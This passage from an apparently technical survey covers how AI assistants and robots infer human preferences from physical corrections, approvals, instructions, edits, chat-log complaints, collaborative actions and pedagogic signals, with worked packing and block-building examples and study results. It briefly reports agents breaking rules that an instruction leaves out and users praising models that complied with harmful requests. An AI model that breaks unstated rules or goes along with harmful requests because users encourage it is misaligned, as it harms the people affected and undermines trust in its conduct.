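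It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction. A person who lowers the cup may also tilt it, and the update treats the tilt as intentional. Losey and colleagues changed only the weight of the feature the push altered most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this cut the number of time steps at which the person had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56.

With 12 real people, the advantage depended on the task. When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, the restricted rule came closer to the right weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle from accidental changes but learned the height less accurately than the full update. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, but it didn't reduce the time or force people used. The restriction is worth having if people mostly correct one thing at a time and the robot could get several things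 wrong.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead describes a method that learns from the whole series of pushes, in which a later push may finish or correct an earlier one.

### Approval depends on what the person expected

Pressing a button takes less effort than pushing an arm, but a press is harder to interpret. The obvious reading is a score of +1 or −1 for whatever the assistant just did. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people instead rewarded and punished according to how well the robot did relative to their expectations. In their version, approval therefore stands for what the assistant did, $\xi_{\text{did}}$, and disapproval for what the person expected, $\xi_{\text{exp}}$:

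$$P(\text{approve} \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(\xi_{\text{did}}; w))}{\exp(\beta\, R(\xi_{\text{did}}; w)) + \exp(\beta\, R(\xi_{\text{exp}}; w))}$$

Suppose the assistant has packed ten plates bare and then wraps one, when the person expected another bare plate. A care-first person approves with probability 0.77 and a speed-first person with probability 0.23, so an approval tells the assistant as much as a correction would. After twenty more wrapped plates, the person expects wrapping. Approval then has probability 0.5 under either goal, so another one teaches the assistant nothing. In practice, the person has probably stopped giving approvals by then. An assistant that treated approvals as scores would find that wrapping no longer raised its score and might go back to bare plates.

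The assistant can't observe what the person expects. It could assume the person expects it to keep doing what it has been doing lately. That would work for plates, but people also have expectations from previous moves and other assistants.

### Words and edits

A single sentence can rule out many behaviours. The assistant scores the sentence by averaging the reward over every behaviour that fits it, then compares that score with the scores of other things the person might have said. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person tells a robot, "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

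The same reasoning can mislead the packing assistant. "Pack the plates" fits both bare and wrapped plates, so its average reward is 0.5 whichever goal the person has. If the assistant thinks the only alternative was "wrap the plates", it expects a speed-first person to choose the vague sentence with probability 0.65 and a care-first person with probability 0.35, so its belief in speed first rises from 0.70 to 0.81. If "don't bother with paper" was also an option, the vague sentence has probability 0.30 under both goals, and the belief stays at 0.70.

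The conclusion therefore depends on what the person could have said but didn't. If the person never thought about paper, they made no choice for the assistant to interpret. This is a serious worry because Huang and colleagues found that agents readily break rules that an instruction leaves out.

An edit to an assistant's text is a more concrete kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that receives an improved version of its path and treats it as preferred to the original. A redrafted email can be interpreted the same way. Gao and colleagues used edits in a similar way in 2024 to learn users' latent preferences. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mention that work among several ways of collecting feedback after release, most of which they consider limited to particular kinds of task.

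Because editing takes effort, an edit is stronger evidence of what a person values than it would be otherwise, and the absence of an edit is weaker evidence. In the plate example, the effort of wrapping might lower the person's reward by 0.3. When effort was ignored, wrapping the plate raised the odds that the person puts care first by a factor of 3.3, and leaving it bare raised the odds that they put speed first by the same factor. With effort included, the factors are 4.6 for wrapping the plate and 2.4 for leaving it bare, because a person who wraps it has gone to some trouble, while one who leaves it bare may simply have let it go. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes emails should learn more from one changed sentence than from ten that the person left alone.

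### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked. They rephrase the question, point out an error or ask for the part that was missing. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

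Finding that feedback automatically was difficult. When the team prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of all the messages that did. A newer model would surely do better, but users sometimes praise responses that are bad. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and encouraged it when it complied.

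Complaints looked more promising, so Liu and colleagues used them for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. With data from WildChat, including the complaints in the rewriting step raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

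Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the measurement. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, such as a reversed condition in code. They then asked models to improve these 2,000 versions with and without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

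They then asked a stronger model to pick the better answer in cases where only the one written with feedback had solved the problem. For the real complaints, it picked the successful answer in only 34% of cases when Gemini had written the answers and 54% when Qwen had. A judge tends to miss errors that a model of similar ability would not have found unaided, and improvements in style easily sway it. This would explain why earlier work that relied on such judges found the feedback useless.

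The planted errors provide stronger evidence than the real complaints. For real complaints, an answer counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, so a model that had just read the complaint was bound to do better. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human annotator on real complaints, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on planted errors.

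For the planted errors, telling each model only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Pointing out the problem without the solution gave Qwen about half of the benefit and Gemini about two thirds.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid both the rewriting and the labels. They show the model the user's next message $o$ and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer $y$ that came before it:

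$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the answer and $\pi$ is the model's probability. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. When the model is given the complaint as well, the words after "yes" become less likely, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes the model less likely to add them next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. The method is therefore related to reward-rational choice, although it has no explicit reward function.

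They trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. Its score on IFEval rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and a judge's taste for style can't explain that gain because a program checks whether the answers follow the instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a general test of helpfulness but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also trains on users' replies and adds their longer conversation history, reports clear gains when it measures results for each user separately.

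Measuring by user matters because much of the feedback is personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the complaints that should apply to everybody who asks the same question, which came to 47.9%. They discarded, for example, a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. Such complaints are noise for training a general model, but an assistant helping that user cook needs them.

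### Reading the person's own work

Most feedback methods need the person to stop and react to the assistant. When the person is also doing part of the task, their own actions can show what they want. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine both sources of feedback in a method called PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback). They test it on pizza making, where a robot arm fetches the ingredients and a person assembles the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but only the person knows how they like to work, such as adding cheese before sauce or having no more than two ingredients on the table at once.

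PIE splits the reward into a known part for finishing the pizza and an unknown part for these preferences:

$$R_{\text{pref}} = w \cdot \left(\phi_R(s, a_R) + \phi_H(s, a_H)\right)$$

The features $\phi_R$ describe the robot's action $a_R$ in the current situation $s$, and $\phi_H$ describe the person's action $a_H$. The same weights $w$ apply to both, so a person putting the cheese on first is evidence that the robot should fetch the cheese first.

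At each step, PIE records the person's action as accepted and everything else they could have done as rejected. If the person presses the green button, it also records the robot's action as accepted and the robot's alternatives as rejected. A red button reverses the two groups. The likelihood of a set of weights is the product over all these records:

$$L(w) = \prod_{\text{records}} \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{accepted}} \exp(\hat\beta_m R(s, a; w))}{\sum_{a \in \text{accepted or rejected}} \exp(\hat\beta_m R(s, a; w))}$$

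The reward $R$ combines the known and unknown parts for whoever took the action, and each type of feedback $m$ has its own assumed beta. PIE keeps a collection of candidate weights. After every step, it adjusts each one to increase this likelihood and uses their average as its estimate.

What the robot infers from a button press no longer depends on what the person expected, but it does depend on how finely the designer divides the robot's options. Suppose the packing assistant left a plate bare when it could have wrapped it in any of nine equally good ways. At beta 2, a green press multiplies the odds that the person puts speed first by 8.3, while a red press multiplies the odds that they put care first by only 1.3. If the designer had treated the nine ways as one option, "wrap it", both factors would have been 3.3.

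Multiplying the records also assumes that each is independent evidence. If a person wraps a bare plate and presses the red button, both actions come from the same annoyance, but the packing assistant would raise its belief in "care first" from 0.30 to 0.83, as if the person had wrapped two plates.

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE with a simulated person in 100 runs of ten pizzas each, and then with 21 people who each made three. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The last column shows the share of the robot's actions that would go against the person's preferences if it acted on its estimate.

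| Feedback used | Weight error, simulation | Weight error, 21 people | Conflicting actions, 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and own actions | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Own actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |

In the simulation, combining the buttons with the person's own work was significantly better than using either alone. With real people, the overall effect of feedback type was not significant (p = 0.07). The error with buttons alone was significantly above the average of the three conditions, but the researchers did not compare the conditions directly. On conflicting actions, learning from the person's own work was slightly better without the buttons than with them, but the difference was well within the noise. The study gives some evidence that watching people work is more useful than waiting for them to press a button, but little evidence that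 adding the buttons helps.

The simulated person was an easier teacher in almost every respect. They pressed a button at every step and always judged correctly whether the robot had taken the best action. Real people press only when they think of it, and Candon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they do so less as a collaboration goes on, so a second, talking robot occasionally reminded participants to give feedback. The simulated person also chose their own actions by the formula that PIE assumes, and worked through more than three times as many pizzas. The published averages don't separate the effects of these differences. An experiment in which the simulated person made only three pizzas and sometimes forgot to press the buttons would help separate them.

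Another difference was that the robot in the main simulation was given the person's true betas, which describe how reliably the person acts. For the real participants, the researchers had to estimate both betas from a single practice pizza. In a second simulation, the robot's final error was significantly higher when it assumed the wrong beta for the person's own actions. The error increased most when the robot treated a fairly erratic person (beta 1) as a reliable one (beta 10), because it then gave too much weight to actions that were partly random.

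A robot that assumes too low a beta learns too little from good evidence. In the main simulation, the largest error, 0.44, came from a robot that learned only from button presses and assumed a beta of 0.1, so it treated flawless presses as nearly random.

PIE also assumes that the person wants the robot to follow the same preferences they follow themselves. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (2023), start from a case where this is false. A person unloading a dishwasher with a robot takes all the glasses because they don't trust the robot with them, and would like it to do the cutlery. Their model therefore gives the person a separate reward for their own share of the work, and assumes they choose actions expecting the robot to take the best complementary action.

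In simulated tidying tasks, the method did well with partners whose behaviour matched its assumptions. It did worse than a rival method when the partner was deliberately teaching, which matched the rival's assumptions. The packing assistant faces the same ambiguity when the person wraps every glass themselves, because they may be showing it how to treat glass or may want it not to touch the glass.

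## Judging whether the person is teaching or only working

A person who wraps a glass in front of the assistant may only want the glass to be safe, or may also want the assistant to learn from watching. Researchers call a person literal if they only pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they choose their actions partly to teach. A literal assistant assumes the person is only pursuing the goal, and a pragmatic assistant assumes the person is also teaching, so the two assistants draw different conclusions from the same action.

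*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. A pedagogic person always takes the grass, because only that route shows the robot that the grass is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

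Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that people do this half the time if the grass is allowed and every time if it is forbidden, so its belief that the grass is forbidden rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A pragmatic robot assumes that a person who wanted to show that the grass was allowed would have walked on it, so its belief rises to 1. Each robot is right if the person is the kind it expects, but the literal robot learns less than it could from a person who is teaching, and the pragmatic robot may become certain of a rule that doesn't exist when the person is only working.

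### Four layers of reasoning

In principle, this reasoning never ends, as Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) point out in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The person thinks about what the assistant believes, the assistant thinks about what the person thinks it believes, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac stop after four layers. In the packing example, suppose the person packs one plate and the assistant then packs one more by itself. As before, beta is 2 and the assistant's belief in care first starts at 0.30.

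1. A literal person thinks only about the plate in their hands, and wraps it with the familiar probabilities of 0.77 (care first) and 0.23 (speed first).
2. A literal assistant expects exactly this. A wrapped plate takes its belief to 0.59, so it wraps the next one. A bare plate takes its belief down to 0.11, so it leaves the next one bare too.
3. A teaching person knows how the literal assistant will react, so they are really choosing for two plates. For somebody who puts care first, wrapping is now worth 1.6 and not wrapping 0.4. They wrap the plate with probability 0.92, and a speed-first person does so with probability 0.08.
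4. A pragmatic assistant assumes that the person has thought all this through. When it sees a wrapped plate, its belief in care first rises to 0.83.

The pragmatic assistant learns as much from one plate as a literal assistant would from two, because it assumes the person was choosing for two. If it were about to pack nine more plates, the same reasoning would multiply the odds that the person puts care first by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, from a single plate.

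Fisac and colleagues do not stop at a fixed layer. They look for an equilibrium, in which the person's rule for choosing actions and the assistant's rule for interpreting them fit each other. Slightly simplified, the two rules are

$$P(a \mid s, b; \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s, b, a; \theta)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid s, b; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $b$ is the assistant's belief before the person's action $a$, and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. $Q$ is the total reward the team can expect after that action, including whatever help the assistant goes on to give. The second rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. The difficulty is that $Q$ depends on what the assistant will have learned, and what it learns depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task. They also assume that the person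 can tell what the assistant currently believes.

One test of the method used a simulated kitchen in which only the robot can purée tomatoes and toast bread. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad, which needs spinach. On their second turn, the person does nothing. A literal robot doesn't treat this as a hint and never infers the right recipe. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and the team makes soup.

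With four possible recipes and a beta of 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. At a beta of 1, where the person acts almost at random, the rates fell to 29% and 24% because the person's actions reveal little about the recipe they want. The comparison changes both partners at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The simulated person also followed the formula the robot assumed, so the 97% is what the method can achieve with an ideal partner.

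A pair of rules can also fit each other without being the pair people would use. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a red and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the blue object works as well as pressing it for the red one, if both partners expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the robot can't work out which one that is from the equations alone.

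### A belief that stops at 0.4

The strongest case for pragmatic assistants comes from an example in which a literal assistant can't be corrected. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. For the wide shape, both blocks go beside the stack. For the tall shape, one goes beside the stack and one goes on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

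| Person's block | Robot's block | Score if the person wants the wide shape | Score if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside | beside | 2 | 0 |
| beside | on top | 0 | 2 |
| on top | beside | 0 | 2 |
| on top | on top | −2 | 0 |

The literal robot assumes that the person picks any block that is right for their shape. Somebody who wants the wide shape has one right move, which is to put the block beside the stack. Somebody who wants the tall shape has two, so they put it there half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is $b$, then after seeing a block beside the stack its belief is

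$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b$ at 0.25, this ceiling is 0.4. The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by putting its block beside the stack. Somebody who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whatever they do. This happens whenever $b$ is below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

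Assuming a more reliable person doesn't raise the ceiling, because 0.4 is already the value for somebody who never makes a mistake. The ceiling comes from the overlap between the two goals. If the person's true goal allows $k$ equally good actions and the rival goal allows $m$, including those $k$, the literal robot's belief in the true goal cannot exceed $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$, where $b$ is its prior belief in that goal. If the rival goal allowed ten actions instead of two, the ceiling at a prior of 0.25 would be 0.77, because a person with the rival goal would be much less likely to choose the one action that also fits the true goal.

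Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in this situation, at least in the short term. That is true within the example, but the person in it can't speak, press a stop button or take a block away. In most kitchens, a person could take the plate out of the box, but only after the robot had made the mistake, which is too late if the mistake breaks something.

### How teaching removes the ceiling

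The pragmatic robot expects the person to have considered how a literal robot would respond. Suppose that the literal robot in the person's mind is somewhat unreliable, with a beta of 1. If the person puts their block beside the stack, that robot will follow suit with probability 0.40. If they put it on top, the robot will correctly put its own beside the stack with probability 0.88. The expected scores are then:

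| | Person's block beside | Person's block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Person wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Somebody who wanted the tall shape had no reason to prefer either move when working alone. Now they prefer to put the block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt. Putting the block beside the stack therefore signals the wide shape. The pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape rises from a prior of 0.25 to 0.55 if the person's beta is 2 and to 0.99 if it is 10, and it approaches 1 as beta grows.

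Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the whole game under two conditions, provided that both partners choose almost perfectly. The first is that no action is best for teaching more than one goal. The second is that teaching doesn't set the team back, because each teaching action is also a first step that a fully informed team could have taken. The assistant then knows the goal after one action, and from there the team does as well as if the assistant had always known it, which no strategy can improve on. Checking the conditions and computing the strategy take about as much work as planning with a known goal, far less than solving a general assistance game.

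The first plate in the packing example meets both conditions, since wrapping it and leaving it bare signal different goals, and each is what a person with that goal would want anyway. A third goal, such as keeping the breakfast plates within reach, would break the first condition, because two actions can't give three goals separate signals. The 2016 paperclip example breaks the second condition because the person gave up 0.02 to teach.

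The requirement that both partners choose almost perfectly is hard to meet. If the literal robot the person imagines has a beta of 10 instead of 1, it puts its block on top 98% of the time after seeing one beside the stack. The person's choice then hardly affects the result, so they have little reason to teach. Even if the person's own beta is 10, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape reaches only 0.32, below the literal robot's maximum. A perfectly rational person would still act on the tiny advantage that remains, but real people probably wouldn't notice it. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in calculations, without human participants.

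### When the person is not teaching

Everything so far assumes that the pragmatic assistant has a teacher to learn from. Milli and Dragan compare all four pairings of person and assistant. Let $U$ be the payoff that the two share, which can be the reward they earn or how accurately the assistant infers the goal. The proof needs three facts, one for each line:

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(\text{teaching}, \text{pragmatic}) &\ge U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \\
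U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) &\ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \\
U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) &\ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})
\end{aligned}
$$

A teaching person does at least as well with a pragmatic assistant as with a literal one, because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a teaching person. With a literal assistant, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person, or there would be no point in teaching. A literal person does at least as well with a literal assistant as with a pragmatic one, because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person. A literal person with a pragmatic assistant therefore comes last or ties for last in every game with a shared payoff. This ranking doesn't require the person to be rational, as long as their teaching does no harm.

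The block example fits this ranking. With a prior of 0.25 for the wide shape and an idealised pragmatic robot that treats each signal as certain, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching person | 75% | 100% |
| Literal person | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right three times out of four. The pragmatic robot always builds the right shape when the person is teaching. But a literal person who wants the tall shape puts the block beside the stack half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape by mistake.

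The ranking shows which pairs do better but not by how much, and a designer choosing an assistant needs to know both. Here the pragmatic robot does 25 points better than the literal robot with a person who teaches and 12.5 points worse with a literal person, so it does better on average if more than a third of people teach. The literal robot is safer only in the sense that its worst result is better. In another game, the pragmatic robot's loss with a literal person could be far larger than its gain with a teacher.

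### What people did on a grid of coloured tiles

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people teach at all. Sixty people recruited online moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Some tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them only had to play. The other half were also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

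People who were only playing took efficient routes. Those who were teaching went out of their way to visit several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only playing, but won about as many points. A standard learning algorithm that assumed the person was only playing also recovered the reward function better from the teaching moves than from the efficient ones.

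Milli and Dragan ran literal and pragmatic robots on these recorded moves and checked how often each picked the right one of the eight reward functions. They took both models of human behaviour, and their settings, from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

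When both robots watched real teachers, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one. The theory predicts that the pragmatic robot will do better, as it did with simulated teachers. The difference with real teachers was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that literal robots are better with teachers, but they show no sign of the advantage that a pragmatic robot is supposed to have.

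Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences between people. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of participants who were only playing, but the pedagogic model fitted better for just 70% of those who were meant to be teaching. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

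This explains only part of the result, as they acknowledge, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead after losing ten points. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and the literal robot handled these better too.

A natural fix is to give the pragmatic robot a model that mixes the two kinds of behaviour. An equal mixture predicted the teachers' moves much better than either pure model, but the robot that used it inferred the reward function no more accurately. A model can predict actions well and still be worse for inferring goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example in which the more faithful model treats one action as equally likely under two goals, so the robot learns nothing from it, while a less faithful model favours the goal that is right more often. The example depends on the robot giving both goals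 equal prior probability when one is twice as common in the data, and with the right prior the more faithful model would have done better.

### Human observers and human speakers

People are a useful comparison because they are much better than these robots at telling when somebody is showing them something. In the 2018 work, Ho and colleagues played the 464 recorded sets of moves to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some participants also learned that the player was trying to show them this. The odds of a correct judgement rose by a factor of 1.5 when the player really was teaching, but by a factor of only 1.14 when participants believed that the player was teaching.

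There was no significant evidence that this belief helped less when it was false. This mildly weakens the worry about pragmatic readers, at least for readers as flexible as people. It also fits Milli and Dragan's broader conclusion, since most of the benefit came from the teaching rather than the interpretation.

The evidence for pragmatic inference is better when people teach with words. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could either tell a tourist which mushroom to take or describe a feature, for example by giving the value of spots. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting only the patch in front of them, and descriptions to those who would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

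Several simulated tourists then learned from the 2,772 messages. One that took them literally earned an average of 0.79 per choice on new patches. A pragmatic one earned 0.83 if it always assumed that the guide was thinking only about the current patch, and 0.94 if it also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a 2022 paper with similar simulations, found that a pragmatic listener can do worse than a literal one if it assumes that the speaker is thinking further ahead than the speaker is.

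The literal tourist was a weak baseline, however. If a guide told it to take the spotted green mushroom, it learned nothing about spots or green, so it chose at random when the next patch had no such mushroom. A literal assistant in Milli and Dragan's sense would at least have inferred that the guide liked that mushroom. All of the pragmatic tourist's gain came from instructions, where it earned 0.42 more than the literal tourist.

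With descriptions, the pragmatic tourist earned 0.07 less. Its model of the guide predicted that guides would exaggerate, such as by saying spots were worth 2 points when they were worth 1, because that would push tourists harder towards good mushrooms. Real guides were teaching, as the model assumed, but they almost always told the truth, so the pragmatic tourist discounted accurate descriptions.

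Small language models still struggle with this problem, even though they have read so much human conversation. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested them on a building game in which three directors each see one side of a structure and instruct a builder. When GPT-5.4-mini played a lone builder that could see every side and choose from a list of legal moves, it finished with 93% of the blocks in place. When it had to rely on directors' instructions, it finished with 46%, even though all the players could still see everything. Prompting the builder to think about what a cooperative speaker would have meant can help, but VanderHoeven and colleagues found that models still struggle when each player knows only part of the answer. Larger models would probably do better.

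### Which assumption to make

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the result, even when its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what the person does. The block example supports this claim. The literal robot fails everybody who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails half of the literal people who want the tall shape, but any of them could have prevented this by putting the block on top.

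This is an advantage if the person sees what the robot does and gets another turn. Someone who has received the wrong shape once may learn to put the block on top. It helps much less on the first attempt, or when the person never finds out how the robot interpreted them. Responding strongly to the wrong cue made the pragmatic robot certain that the grass was forbidden. Nobody has yet tested whether people adapt to a pragmatic robot quickly enough to make up for its early mistakes.

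A pragmatic assistant is therefore a reasonable choice when the person knows it is learning from them, has a clear signal for each goal and can quickly undo a misunderstanding. A literal assistant is better when it learns from recordings of people who didn't know they would be used for teaching, serves a varied group of users, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. The packing assistant can sometimes tell without calculation whether the person is teaching or only working. For example, if the person wrapped a plate while the assistant was in another room, they can't have been trying to teach it.

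An assistant could also infer from the person's actions whether they are teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) built an observer that starts out unsure and updates its beliefs about both the player's intentions and the colours. The observer gave a significantly higher probability of teaching to players who were teaching. Sumers and colleagues successfully used a similar idea to infer how far ahead a guide was thinking, but Milli and Dragan's mixture model brought no improvement, so the approach is promising but unproven.

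Milli and Dragan would rather focus on making robots easier to teach, and they suggest that simpler robots may be better for this. The literal packing assistant has that advantage because it counts every wrapped plate equally, and a person who wants it to be more certain can wrap another.

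## Showing the person what the assistant has understood

The person will wrap another plate for the assistant's benefit only if they know it is still unsure, but they can see only what it does next. After one wrapped plate, its belief that the person puts care first is 0.59 at a beta of 2 and 0.99 at a beta of 10, and in both cases it wraps the next plate. The person concludes that it has understood and goes back to their own boxes. Later they leave a single breakfast plate bare. At a beta of 2, this lowers the assistant's belief back to 0.30, and it packs the next serving plate without paper. Its earlier behaviour gave the person no warning that one bare plate would be enough to make it stop wrapping serving plates.

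People also teach badly when they misunderstand how the learner learns. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. One lesson was meant to show different shapes and colours, but two of the tokens were circles, so the robot learned only about colours. For some participants, a language model compared what they said they were trying to teach with what the robot had learned, and they received feedback on the mismatch. They taught significantly better than people who were told only how well the robot was doing or who got no feedback. A teacher who sees only a poor score still has to guess which part of the lesson the robot missed.

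### Three sets of weights

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, distinguish the person's values, the assistant's estimate of them, and the person's estimate of that estimate. After the first wrapped plate, the packing example might look like this:

| | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The assistant's estimate of those values | 0.45 | 0.55 |
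| What the person thinks the assistant's estimate is | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The value gap, the difference between the person's values and the assistant's estimate of them, is 0.25 on each weight. The person takes one wrapped plate as proof that the assistant shares their values, so they can't see the gap and stop correcting the assistant. A person who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the assistant still puts speed first, wastes time repeating corrections it has already learned from.

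An explanation changes only what the person thinks the assistant believes, so it can narrow the value gap only if the person then gives better feedback. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) expected explanations to improve feedback and proposed experiments on which ones work best. Yuan and colleagues tested this expectation with people.

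### The scout game

In their game, a person commands three robot scouts, who must cross a map of 20 by 20 tiles from one corner to the other. Most of the map is hidden until a scout comes near. The four goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The scouts do all the moving but can't see the weights, which appear only on the person's screen.

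In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The scouts update their estimate of the weights, then move. They can't propose another route until the next round, so the person can't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

The scouts begin with 25% on each goal and learn from an answer in two steps. The first uses what the answer says. In a Boltzmann model of the person, the probability that they accept route $i$ is

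$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_i)}{\exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_i) + \exp(\beta_1\, w \cdot f_{\neg i})}$$

where $f_i$ describes how well plans with that route serve the four goals and $f_{\neg i}$ does the same for plans without it. With $m_i$ equal to 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the direction in which the answer pushes the weights is

$$g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_i (m_i - p_i)(f_i - f_{\neg i})$$

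and the scouts move their estimate by $\eta\, g(m)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Accepting a route that serves exploration well raises the weight of exploration, and an answer the scouts expected changes little.

The other step uses the fact that the person gave this answer and not another, which is a form of pragmatic inference. Three routes allow eight combinations of acceptances and rejections. The scouts assume that the person tends to choose the combination that will bring the estimate closest to the true weights $w^*$:

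$$q(m) \propto \exp\left(-\beta_2 \lVert w + \eta\, g(m) - w^* \rVert^2\right)$$

The scouts don't know $w^*$, so they use their estimate from the first step instead. This moves the estimate by a further $2\beta_2\eta^2\left(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_q[g]\right)$, away from the average effect of all the answers the person could have given. Finally, they adjust the weights to stay positive and add up to 100%.

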